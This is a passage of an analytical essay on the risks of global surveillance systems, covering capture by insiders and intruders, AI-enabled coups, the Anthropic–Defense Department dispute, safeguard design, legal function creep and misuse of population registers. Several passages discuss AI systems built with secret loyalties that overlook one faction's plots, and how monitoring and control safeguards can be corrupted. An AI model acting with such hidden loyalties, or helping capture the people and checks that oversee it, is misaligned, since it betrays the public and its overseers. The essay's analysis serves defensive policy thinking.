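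An AI system would lack some human motives for abusing surveillance, such as promoting relatives or winning elections, but somebody would still have to train it, write its instructions and decide when to replace it. Those people control the system as long as they can switch it off. If they can't, nobody can correct a mistake in its goals. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, list a takeover by AI that humans cannot overpower separately from a takeover by whichever humans control it.

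### Routes to capture

Insiders could seize the system. They would first obtain the credentials needed to search the feeds and change the detection software. They would then exempt themselves from monitoring, perhaps by adding their names to a list of officers on secret duties. After that, they could watch everyone likely to resist, such as rival commanders, judges and newspaper editors, and arrest them before they had agreed on a plan. They could also listen in on people to find out who would side with them, which plotters in an ordinary coup have to guess.

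Ubiquitous surveillance would protect a lawful government against plotters who had no access to the system. It would probably make coups rarer overall, but make a coup by the people who run the system much harder to defeat.

An elected government could get the same result without breaking the law. It could replace the overseers as their terms expired and persuade the legislature to widen the list of acts that the system exists to stop. It could then use the system against the organizers of the next opposition campaign. In March 1933, Germany's parliament voted 444 to 94 to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it, after the police had arrested many of the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding. Once a legislature has approved the new rules, an official who refuses to carry them out is breaking the law, whereas one who refuses to take part in a coup has the law on his side, at least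 at first.

A global surveillance system could become oppressive gradually, without a plot or a clear moment when people knew they had to resist. Bostrom's standard would allow preventive policing of acts that 99 per cent of people strongly disapprove of, which could still leave up to 80 million people who do not. If officials later relaxed the standard to 90 per cent, that number could reach 800 million, enough to include most religious minorities and nearly every unpopular political movement.

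Intruders could also capture a system from outside. In 2004, somebody broke into Vodafone's telephone exchanges in Greece and activated software that the manufacturer had included for lawful police wiretaps. The intruders listened to about 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's, until engineers found the rogue programs in March 2005. Vodafone had not been using the interception software itself, which suggests that a surveillance system kept on standby could also be captured.

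An intruder could exploit a global system by controlling only part of it. Recordings of a few hundred officials might be enough for blackmail. The intruder could also train the detection software to ignore one group's preparations for an attack, and everyone else would still believe that the system protected them.

### When machines replace the staff

Past rulers who wanted to watch everyone needed many people to help them. In 1989, the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and between 170,000 and 190,000 informants in a country of just over 16 million people. That is roughly one full-time employee for every 180 people, or one person in 60 counting the informants. At the same ratios, a worldwide system would need 44 million full-time employees and nearly 90 million informants.

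The High-tech Panopticon could operate with far fewer people. Reviewing 8 million alarms in a day would take 170,000 officers, or one for every 47,000 people. If better software cut the alarms to about 16,000, including those for real plotters, roughly 330 officers could review them. The group doing the watching could therefore be very small, though these figures leave out the technicians and the police who make arrests.

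A ruler who depends on a quarter of a million helpers has to keep most of them loyal, and any of them might leak a document, warn a friend or ignore an order. With only 330 helpers, the ruler can choose each one personally. Still, needing many helpers was never a strong check on surveillance, since the Stasi found enough willing people for nearly forty years.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the loss of this check in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought. They argue that people who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, and that AI able to do the work of soldiers and officials would remove that need. They identify three things that would make such a coup easier, and each has a counterpart in a surveillance system:

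- Leaders could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to them personally. The head of a monitoring agency could replace officers who might object with software that never would.
- Somebody could build a secret loyalty into an AI system that otherwise seems to work properly. Detection software of this kind might catch every ordinary criminal and overlook one faction's plot.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful AI. They could search everybody's recordings for weaknesses while their opponents had nothing comparable.

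Their proposed remedies include rules against AI systems helping with coups, audits for secret loyalties, and shared access to the strongest capabilities. Their argument is about what AI could make possible, and nobody has yet carried out a coup this way, so it doesn't provide a yearly probability to replace one in a thousand. But it is a reason to expect the probability to rise as machines take over more of the work.

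Automation also has a benefit, because fewer employees would be able to spy on a former spouse, sell recordings or sabotage the system out of hatred. But no corrupt clerk could impose a permanent tyranny, as the head of an automated agency might. Engineers could also train the software to refuse unlawful orders, perhaps more reliably than a frightened clerk would, but this protection would last only until somebody retrained or replaced the software.

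### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

If clerks and soldiers can no longer refuse to cooperate, the companies that supply the software still might. A 2026 dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense is the clearest recent test of how effective such a refusal is.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Defense Department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for either use, and that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to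 address. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier could have a veto over the department.

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it.

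Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that the designation under one statute was illegal. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on the company's conduct, not its motives. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that "a contractor's honest and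 upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November, though Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thought it would probably rehear the case. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but the rest of the government may use Claude.

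Anthropic's refusal kept its own product out of one kind of use but could not stop the department from getting the same capability elsewhere. Hegseth said that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break. Anthropic also could not have enforced its restrictions while the contract lasted. The District Court for the Northern District of California found that the restrictions were purely contractual. The company could not see what officials asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

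A restriction built into the model would be harder to ignore. But the appeals court's majority counted such restrictions among the reasons the department could treat Anthropic as a risk. If that ruling stands, an American company that builds technical limits into a surveillance system gives the government legal grounds to exclude the company.

Refusal was also expensive. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. It could survive that loss, as investors valued it at almost $2 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A smaller supplier might have given in. Congress could reduce that cost. The *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that by July a defence bill included language against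 designating an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms.

The government has a serious argument. Voters can remove a president but not the directors of a software company, and a company that could veto uses of a global monitoring system would be one of the system's unelected controllers. The department demanded permission for any lawful use, which is not the same as a plan to monitor Americans. How much surveillance that permission would allow depends on how well the legal limits hold.

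### Testing the safeguards

The most obvious protection is to divide authority. Suppose five officials each hold a key, and nobody can change what the system looks for unless all five agree. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, coerced or deceived, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 100,000. But if there is also a 2 per cent chance of a single event that compromises all of them, the total risk rises to about 2 per cent, 2,000 times as high.

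Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In a surveillance system, one president might appoint all five key-holders, one emergency law might bind them all, or they might all use the same faulty device. Someone could also use the system's own data to blackmail them all. Adding five more key-holders would leave the total chance of capture at about 2 per cent, while halving the chance of the common event would halve the total. If the 2 per cent applied to each decade, the chance of capture over fifty years would be nearly 10 per cent, about twice what a yearly chance of one in a thousand would give.

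The key-holders therefore need to differ. They could live in different countries, be appointed by different bodies and use equipment from different makers. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly suggest spreading the data centres and chip supply chain for advanced AI across democratic countries. If one country held all of a surveillance system's computers, its army could seize them whatever the key-holders decided.

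Dividing authority also makes the system slower to respond. If each key-holder had a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable or unwilling in a real emergency, all five would approve a necessary change only 59 per cent of the time. Requiring any three of the five would raise this to 99 per cent. But a usurper would then need only three, and the risk from separate failures would grow from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 117. Including the common event, the total risk would be about 2.8 per cent. Key-holders could control changes to the rules and the software, but they would have to trust other people with daily use, since an officer might have only minutes to stop an attack.

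Audit logs record who watched whom, and cryptography can make any later alteration obvious. This should deter an officer from spying on a neighbour, and published totals could reveal gradual drift in how the system is used. Logs offer much less protection against an elected government that changes the law, because the thousands of searches they recorded would be lawful. They also work only if somebody reads them and can punish the abuses they find. Courts can be slow to give a final answer. Judge Lin's final ruling came six months after Trump's order, although she had blocked the government's measures much earlier with a temporary injunction. In a thought experiment by MacAskill and Moorhouse, technology and events move ten times as fast while people think no faster. At that pace, six months in court would be like five years today.

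Cryptographic limits can do more, because they don't depend on anyone's obedience. A designer can encrypt stored recordings and split the key into five shares, so that any three can rebuild it but two reveal nothing about it. A thief who copied the archive would get only scrambled data. Encryption protects the live feed much less well, because software that has to stop an attack in progress must interpret the video as it arrives, and an officer must be able to see it. A government could also order everybody to install an update that sent it a second copy of the feed.

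Huemer and Bostrom would both have the officials watched as well. This would make it harder for insiders to plan a coup in secret, but it is hard to decide who should see the officials' recordings. If the public could see everything, attackers would learn what the system looks for. If only other officials could see the recordings, one faction might control both the officials being watched and those watching them.

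Bostrom's idea of sending anonymized clips to 100 randomly chosen citizens might work better for monitoring officials than for monitoring the public. Nobody can bribe or threaten panel members in advance without knowing who they will be. Software would still choose which clips the panels saw, so a usurper would try to corrupt it first. To guard against this, teams in several countries could each write their own version, and a panel would review any clip that at least one version flagged. This would produce more false alarms, but there are few enough officials that the panels could handle the extra clips.

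## Whether legal limits on surveillance powers hold

Split keys, audit logs and citizen panels can enforce a rule, but they protect nobody once officials change what the rule allows. In democracies this usually happens through function creep, the spread of powers or data beyond their original purpose. It doesn't require a plot, and the people responsible often believe they are doing their jobs well.

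Part of the cause is that data is easy to reuse. A database of phone calls may take years to build, but searching it for a second purpose takes seconds, and supporters of the second use can say that the intrusion has already happened. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, told Congress in January 2026 that it would be a mistake to demand "a separate warrant" for information the government already had, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). Merging databases also allows new uses without new collection. If one database holds a person's address and another holds their immigration status, officials can combine them to learn whom to arrest and where.

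Surveillance powers can also grow within the law. Legislators use broad words because they cannot foresee every case, and an agency may interpret those words in secret. Legislators add expiry dates to win over doubters, but by then the agency depends on the power and legislators don't want to be blamed for ending it. Each expansion looks small because people compare the new power with the one just before it instead of the original. Twenty expansions of 10 per cent each would make a power nearly seven times as broad.

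### Section 215 and the meaning of "relevant"

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed in October 2001, let the FBI ask the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to order businesses to hand over records for terrorism and espionage investigations. From 2006, the law required the records to be "relevant" to an investigation, as a suspect's hotel bills might be. In May of that year, the government persuaded the court that nearly all Americans' call records were relevant, arguing that analysts could find a terrorist's unknown contacts only by searching everybody's calls. The ruling gave legal cover to collection that the NSA had been doing since 2001 on the president's authority alone.

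Senator Ron Wyden, who knew how the government was interpreting the Patriot Act but could not reveal it, warned in 2011 that the public would be stunned to find out. The public learned of it in June 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. That August, seven years after accepting the interpretation, the court wrote its first full opinion explaining it.

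In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 of the Patriot Act had never authorized the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. Congress voted the next month to end bulk collection and let the NSA request only call records connected to particular suspects. The narrower programme still collected 534 million records in 2017, many of them duplicates, from 40 targets. In 2018 the NSA found that phone companies had been sending it records it had no right to hold. It shut the programme down, and Section 215 expired in March 2020.

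The limit failed for seven years while the interpretation of the law was secret, and Congress restored the limit about two years after the leak. Judges, two presidents and the congressional intelligence committees knew about the programme before the leak but did not stop it.

### Section 702 and the FBI's searches

The problem with Section 702 was more how the government used the data than what it collected. The law, which Congress passed in 2008, lets agencies target foreigners without a separate court order for each one. When a target writes to an American, the American's messages enter the database too, and the FBI can search for them by name. Until April 2024 the rules required each search to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

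Government auditors saw few problems for several years. From about 2016 they found more and more improper FBI searches, many by staff who misunderstood the standard, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). One tool let an agent search a large batch of names with a single justification, so one bad decision could produce many violations. In 2018 the surveillance court found that the FBI's practices violated both the statute and the Constitution. The FBI began requiring written justifications, but serious violations continued in 2020 and 2021.

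The FBI's internal audits found 278,000 improper searches, according to the Cato Institute (2026). The Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, says that agents lacked good grounds for searches on protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The public learned the scale of these searches in 2023, when the government declassified court opinions.

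Later reforms worked better. The FBI changed its software so that searches left out Section 702 data unless the user chose to include it. It also required advance approval for some searches and introduced penalties for repeated carelessness. In April 2024 Congress wrote many of these measures into law, banned most searches meant only to find evidence of a crime, and required approval for every search for an American. Searches for Americans fell 94 per cent, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The government's fact sheet *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) puts compliance at 98.9 per cent. At that rate, about 80 of the 7,413 searches would have been improper.

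This is good evidence that a government can repair a limit on a power while still using it. The repair may not last. The inspector general had only one year of data from after the 2024 law and declined to conclude that the problems were over. The FBI's audit office was short of staff, and in March 2025 its employees learned that it would lose its separate status. Several FBI and Justice Department officials also feared that the new limits were leading staff to avoid searches they ought to run, and that they might miss a threat as a result.

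The official count also left some searches out. On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court objected to filters that let analysts narrow a larger set of results to one American's messages without the approvals and records the law requires, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, gives a more favourable account, in which the Justice Department has decided that using the filter counts as a search and the FBI now records it as one. But in late October, six weeks after the legal deadline for publishing the ruling or a summary, it was still secret, so voters could not read it while Congress debated the law, as had also happened with Section 215.

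The 2024 law that tightened the rules on searching the database also widened the surveillance that fills it. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center objected in testimony to Congress that the law let the government compel help from "a dizzying range" of companies, which she thinks vastly expands the programme's possible reach (Goitein, 2026). According to the Volokh Conspiracy, the change was necessary because a narrow court ruling had excluded important new intermediaries.

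Congress had renewed Section 702 each time it was due to expire, but in 2026 it failed to. Kim (2026), in *House approves short-term extension of key surveillance law*, reports that in April the House rejected a five-year extension with some reforms and blocked an 18-month one without any. Two short extensions followed. On 11 June the House voted down another by 218 to 198, and the law lapsed the next day. Privacy was part of the reason, but IBTimes UK reports that Democrats also would not support an extension while Bill Pulte, a housing official, was acting director of national intelligence.

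The lapse changed very little at first, because the March ruling had authorized another year of collection. In November the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, told a hearing that the number of communications collected had not fallen substantially, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) reports that two Senate committee chairmen had already asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. By 18 November negotiators had not decided whether to include a renewal in the annual defence bill. In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) sees that plan as a way to renew the law before a new Democratic majority can reform it.

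### Contact tracing and asylum fingerprints

During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments asked people to record whom they had met and promised to use the records only to trace infections. Singapore's TraceTogether app exchanged coded identifiers with nearby phones. The records stayed on each phone until its owner tested positive, but the government held the key that turned the codes back into names. In January 2021, when more than three-quarters of residents had joined, a minister told parliament that the police could demand the data under their ordinary powers. They had already done so once, in a murder case. The minister in charge of the app admitted that he had not thought of those powers when he made the promise. Within a month, parliament limited police use to seven categories of serious crime, but the law also allowed that use to continue for as long as the programme lasted.

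Germany's Luca app recorded visits to bars and restaurants for contact tracing, and German law forbade any other use of the data. The app encrypted each visit with a key divided between the health office and the venue, so the office could read the record only with the venue's cooperation. In November 2021 a man died after a fall outside a restaurant in Mainz, and the police wanted witnesses. The local health office entered an infection that had not happened, which released the details of 21 guests. After a broadcaster revealed this in January 2022, prosecutors apologized and admitted that they had no legal basis for using the data. Dividing the key did not protect the guests' data because the people who held the two parts either believed the false reason for using it or went along with it.

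Each expansion of Eurodac, the European Union's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, was public and lawful. The database began operating in 2003 to help governments work out which country should handle an asylum claim. From July 2015, a new regulation also let police search it in cases of terrorism and other serious crime, after they had tried other databases. The EU's data protection supervisor had objected that nobody had shown a need for this. In 2024, legislators added facial images and lowered the minimum age for collecting biometrics from 14 to six. The people in the database could not vote in European elections, so legislators faced little electoral pressure from them.

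### Tax, health and food-aid records in the United States

Congress gave tax returns strong protection in 1976, after President Nixon had tried to use them against his enemies. Many immigrants without legal status file returns, partly because the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) long assured them that it would keep their details confidential. In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security agreed that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could request addresses under an exception for criminal investigations. ICE asked about roughly 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied about 47,000 addresses.

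In May 2025, a federal judge refused to block the agreement itself. That November, another judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, found that the IRS had carried it out unlawfully. This was partly because the exception requires the requesting agency to supply the person's address, and ICE often had not. She ordered the IRS to stop, but ICE had already received the addresses.

Something similar happened with records from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In June 2025 reporters revealed that federal health officials had given Homeland Security the details of enrollees in several states. Twenty states sued, and in August Judge Vince Chhabria blocked the use of their residents' data for immigration enforcement. In December he ruled that the government could share basic details, including immigration status and the addresses that immigration officers most needed,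 but not the rest of the health records, including medical histories.

The Agriculture Department also demanded state records on people who receive food aid, saying it wanted to find fraud. More than twenty states refused and went to court, and in October 2025 Judge Maxine Chesney blocked the department from enforcing its demand against them. This ruling worked better than the tax ruling because it came before those states had handed over any records.

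### Limits that held

The most reliable protection in these cases was never creating the data. Germany's official Corona-Warn-App, unlike Luca, did its matching on people's phones. Each phone broadcast random codes and stored the codes it received. When somebody tested positive, they could publish the codes their phone had sent, and every other phone checked its stored codes for a match. The authorities never learned who had met whom, so the police had no contact records to request. Norway first chose an app that sent people's movements to a central database. The country's data protection authority objected in June 2020, and the health institute suspended the app and deleted the data.

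A central store of data can also stay closed if the law is explicit enough. Germany photographs lorries to collect motorway tolls, and the law forbids anyone to seize or use the toll data under any other statute. Between 2008 and 2013, a lorry driver fired at other vehicles on German motorways hundreds of times. Investigators wanted the toll data to find him but didn't get it. The limit held, but the police turned to a different kind of surveillance, setting up their own number-plate readers, and caught him in June 2013.

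Legal limits on the use of American census data have a mixed record. Congress suspended the data's confidentiality during the Second World War, and in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington, D.C. But in 1980, when four FBI agents with a search warrant arrived at a census office in Colorado Springs, an employee held them off until her superiors resolved the matter, and the bureau released no confidential information. In 2010 the Justice Department concluded that even the Patriot Act did not override the census law, although the government had been reading that Act broadly enough to cover almost every phone call in the country.

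Courts have also ended whole programmes. In 2010 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that made phone companies keep everyone's call records, and ordered the companies to delete the stored records. In 2014 the EU's highest court annulled the directive that required such laws. Britain passed a replacement law within about three months, so the courts upheld the limit but governments kept resisting it.

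| Programme | Where the data was | Law against other uses | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether | On phones, but the government could decode it | None until 2021, only a promise | Police obtained it |
| Luca | In a central store, encrypted | Explicit ban | Police obtained it once, and reporters found out |
| Corona-Warn-App | On phones, and nobody could decode the contacts centrally | General privacy law | Police had no contact records to request |
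| Lorry tolls | In a central store | Explicit ban, including on seizure | Police did without it |
| US census | In a central store | Explicit ban | Congress suspended the ban in wartime; it held in 1980 |
| Eurodac | In a central store | Limited purpose, which legislators changed | Police gained lawful access |
| US tax records | In a central store | Ban with exceptions | ICE obtained addresses before a judge intervened |

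An explicit ban is more reliable than a promise, because ordinary police powers can override a promise. Exceptions weaken a ban, and so does a legislature that wants the data. It also helps if someone outside the agency can refuse to hand over the data, as the census employee and the states did, because a court can prevent a transfer more easily than it can make officials forget what they have learned.

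Ubiquitous surveillance could make only limited use of the safest design. The tags in Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon upload everything. They could instead analyse the video themselves and transmit only alarms, which would leave no central archive of innocent people's lives. But the authorities would still have to update the software as new weapons appeared, and an update could make every tag look for something else. That change might be as secret as the court's reading of "relevant".

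These cases are a biased sample, which could make failures look more or less common than they are. Limits that hold rarely make news. If officials misused 50 of 1,000 databases, and reporters uncovered 40 of those but wrote about only five of the databases that were not misused, nearly nine in ten known cases would be failures, although the true rate would be 5 per cent. On the other hand, secret misuse may never come out, and an agency with no auditors can look cleaner than one that checks itself. Outsiders know about the FBI's 278,000 improper searches largely because the FBI created an office to look for them. The known cases show how limits fail, but they can't be used to calculate how often.

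None of these failures turned a democracy into a tyranny. Most affected particular groups, and courts or legislatures eventually corrected several. They support the claim that legal limits tend to fail, which is much weaker than the claim that such failures end in permanent tyranny.

### Whether the lessons carry over to a global system

Many of the corrections depended on someone outside the system. Snowden flew to Hong Kong before he gave the documents to journalists, including some from the *Guardian*, a British newspaper. In July 2013 British officials supervised the destruction of the paper's computers in London, but the *Guardian* had copies of the documents abroad and continued to publish. Under a single global system, a leaker like Snowden would have nowhere to go, and cameras might show officials what he was copying.

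Pressure from foreign courts has also led to limits on surveillance. In 2015 and again in 2020, the EU's highest court struck down agreements that let companies send Europeans' data to the United States, because American law gave Europeans too little protection from surveillance. The American government responded in 2022 by setting new limits on surveillance and creating a body to hear complaints. A global authority would face no foreign court able to block valuable trade. A federation of national systems would keep some of this pressure, provided its members could criticize one another and did not all use the same secret rules.

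National limits on surveillance often protect only a country's own citizens. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* points out that even the warrant requirement reformers want would cover only Americans. If one dominant state ran a global system under such rules, most people would be in the same position as Section 702's foreign targets. A treaty could improve on current law by giving everyone the same rights. It could also require unanimous consent for any change, which would make open expansion like Eurodac's much harder. But that requirement would not stop officials from secretly reinterpreting the treaty, since they would claim to be applying it as written.

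Extensions of surveillance powers would also be easier to defend if the system's purpose were to prevent extinction. A police force that wants toll data has to argue that catching one gunman is worth the intrusion. An agency charged with preventing extinction could argue that a new power lowers the risk by one in a million, which for eight billion people is an expected saving of 8,000 lives, without counting future generations. Outsiders could rarely disprove such a small estimate, and almost any single extension would look worthwhile.

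## Registries and biometric databases taken over by new rulers

A government that keeps every promise it made about a database can still lose control of it if new rulers take over the country. The officials who ran the database may flee, or they may stay and work for the new regime.

A new ruler seizing data is a different problem from an existing government misusing its own. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) describes two well-known examples of misuse. The Rwandan authorities used their own population register to plan the killings of 1994, and in 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the military maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each block. A more decent government could have refused to do either, but its decency would not have protected the records from a conqueror.

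### The Dutch population register

In the 1930s the Netherlands reorganized its municipal population records to follow each person "from cradle to grave". H. W. Methorst, the country's chief statistician, used that phrase and expected the system to simplify administration and improve social research. Methorst and Lentz (1936) described it in a German statistical journal, in *The National Census and the New Unified System Introduced in the Netherlands*. Jacob Lentz later ran the national inspectorate that supervised the registers.

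Germany invaded the Netherlands in May 1940, and that October the occupiers ordered an identity card for everybody over 14. Lentz designed the card, which carried a photograph and a fingerprint. Its background pattern disappeared under a quartz lamp, and acetone damaged its printed text. German experts thought it much harder to forge than their own country's card, according to DBNL's *Persoonsbewijs in Nederland ingevoerd*. Even a perfect forgery could fail a check against the records, because Lentz's office in The Hague kept a receipt for every card, with the holder's photograph and signature. The police could use these receipts to check quickly whether a card was genuine, according to Anne Frank House's *State Inspectorate of Population Registers*.

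In January 1941 Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who headed the occupation government in the Netherlands, ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) reports that 160,820 people registered and that, as far as is known, hardly anybody refused. Officials copied the information onto people's ordinary population cards. Lentz's inspectorate then made two copies of a central card index of Jews, one of them for the German agency that selected people for deportation. By late August 1941 the index covered everyone who had registered, and Wimmer, a senior German official in the occupation government, recommended it to every branch of the administration, police and judiciary. He pointed out that because the index was closely connected to the ordinary register, clerks could record changes of address quickly.

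The pre-war register recorded religion, but the Nazis defined Jews by ancestry and had to collect that information themselves. They inherited trained staff, a nearly complete record of the population and a routine for keeping addresses current, which they used to produce a national index of Jews in less than eight months. Deportations to the death camps began in July 1942.

### How much the register explains

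Only 27 per cent of the 140,000 people in the Netherlands whom the Nazis classed as full Jews survived the occupation, compared with 60 per cent in Belgium and 75 per cent in France. Many writers have blamed the Dutch register for the difference, perhaps too readily.

The Dutch historian Hans Blom gives the register a large role, stressing the efficiency of the Dutch bureaucracy, above all its almost complete registration of the population and its hard-to-forge cards. Seltzer and Anderson also consider the register important. They note that Jewish refugees from Germany died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and think the best explanation is that more of the refugees avoided registering. Croes found no such advantage for German Jews outside Amsterdam. In Amsterdam, another possible explanation is that German Jews held important positions on the Jewish Council, through which the occupiers controlled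 the Jewish population, and may have been able to protect one another for a while.

Historians who compare the three countries directly put more weight on other causes. Griffioen and Zeller, in *The Netherlands*, start with who controlled the deportations. In the Netherlands the German police had almost complete control, under a civilian regime full of committed Nazis. They had less control in Belgium, which was under military rule, and in France they had to work with the Vichy government. The German police in the Netherlands also deceived Jews by issuing tens of thousands of temporary exemptions and then withdrawing them one by one, so many people waited instead of hiding. In Belgium, violent raids quickly convinced Jews that they had to go into hiding. Dutch networks for hiding people developed only after the strikes of April and May 1943, when the Germans had already taken most of the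 country's Jews.

Police cooperation doesn't correlate closely with the death rates either. Ordinary French police arrested two-thirds of the Jews deported from France, compared with a quarter for the Dutch police and a sixth for the Belgian police. Yet France had the highest survival rate of the three, partly because its government stopped large-scale arrests in October 1942 after protests from the churches.

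Croes's main objection to the usual explanations is that survival varied widely within the Netherlands. In Winschoten, 12 per cent of 430 Jews survived, while in Enschede 52 per cent of 1,264 did. Officials had registered Jews the same way in both towns, so registration alone did not guarantee death. This is a good argument against treating the register as decisive. But registration could still have lowered survival in every town, and comparing towns that all registered Jews the same way cannot show whether it did.

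A register also lists people's homes but not where they are hiding. Croes estimates that at least 28,000 Jews went into hiding and that the police and their helpers caught at least 12,000 of them. Griffioen and Zeller think the share caught was closer to a third. Many of these captures depended on betrayal and bounty hunters, including a gang of 54 Dutch Nazis who caught about 8,370 Jews, some of them in hiding.

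Even as a minor cause, the Dutch register could have led to thousands of deaths. If Dutch Jews had survived at the same rate as Jews in Belgium, about 46,000 more would have lived. Nobody knows how much of that gap was due to registration, but a tenth would be 4,600 people.

### Destroying the records, or refusing to use them

On 27 March 1943, members of the Dutch resistance dressed as policemen set off explosives inside the Amsterdam registry. They destroyed only about 15 per cent of the files, by the usual estimate, and the Germans executed twelve of the participants. The attack probably saved many people, but it came eight months after the deportations began.

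In April 1944, at the urging of the resistance, six British aircraft destroyed the building in The Hague that held the central file of identity cards. The raid killed 59 employees, including some who had been secretly altering documents to sabotage identity checks. Forging cards and looking after people in hiding then became much easier, according to Anne Frank House. The National Holocaust Museum's *Identity Cards and Forgeries* credits one forger who worked before the raid, the German Jewish artist Alice Cohn, with saving hundreds of people by changing the photographs and details on cards.

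After the war the new Dutch government tried to get rid of the remaining records. It destroyed the registration forms and in 1946 told municipalities to send in every population card marked with a "J". But many municipalities had kept copies of the lists they made for the German police, and decades later Croes used them to calculate the survival rates. His research is valuable, but it was possible only because the government had missed many of the copies.

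Officials could also have obstructed the work from inside, but *Ambtelijk verzet tegen Jodenvervolging was zeldzaam en opvallend* (Bakker, 2020) finds that only a small number of employees at the Dutch population registers resisted. The heads of the ministries had agreed with the Germans to cooperate loyally.

The most famous counterexample is René Carmille, who ran the national statistics service in Vichy France and secretly worked for the Resistance. His office had punch-card machines, and its 1941 census asked people whether they were Jewish. By the usual account, Carmille delayed the work and kept the machines from ever processing the answers to that question. The Germans arrested him in 1944, and he died in Dachau in January 1945.

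Admirers say Carmille saved tens of thousands of people, but this is hard to establish. The Paris police already had a card index of Jews, compiled from compulsory declarations in 1940, and could use it without his machines. Seltzer and Anderson, relying on a French inquiry of 1996, are much more critical. They count him among the statisticians who took advantage of the occupation to propose ambitious new data collection, and they attribute this to professional zeal and bureaucratic opportunism. He may have built a powerful system because he believed in it and then sabotaged one of its uses. Any protection this gave depended on one man's willingness to deceive his superiors, and it could last only until they found him out.

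### Afghanistan after August 2021

During much of the war in Afghanistan, foreign governments and international institutions paid for databases that were used to identify suspects, issue identity cards and keep nonexistent soldiers off the payroll. Some of the equipment and records were left behind when the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans*, from March 2022, examines six systems.

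| System | Some of what it held | What was known about Taliban access in March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| National identity cards | Fingerprints, iris scans, religion, ethnicity, tribe, profession | The Taliban had taken over the government that ran it |
| US military biometric database | Records of at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan, including people who worked on American projects | They had reportedly captured handheld devices that stored some of the records |
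| Afghan police and army biometric database | Fingerprints, iris scans and photographs | Unknown |
| Police and army payroll | Addresses, relatives, and two people who had vouched for each recruit | Accounts conflicted |
| Intelligence service payroll | Similar details about its staff | One unnamed former official said they had everything, which nobody had confirmed |
| Supreme Court payroll | Judges' fingerprints, iris scans, addresses, families and cars | Judges were convinced that they had it |

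Accounts conflict over whether the Taliban could use the police and army payroll system, which held some of the most dangerous data. One former official told a journalist that they could. But a former government adviser told Human Rights Watch that ministry staff had lost access a week before Kabul fell and believed the Americans had removed the servers. If that is right, the records were removed shortly before the Taliban could seize them. The American government gave no substantive answer when asked.

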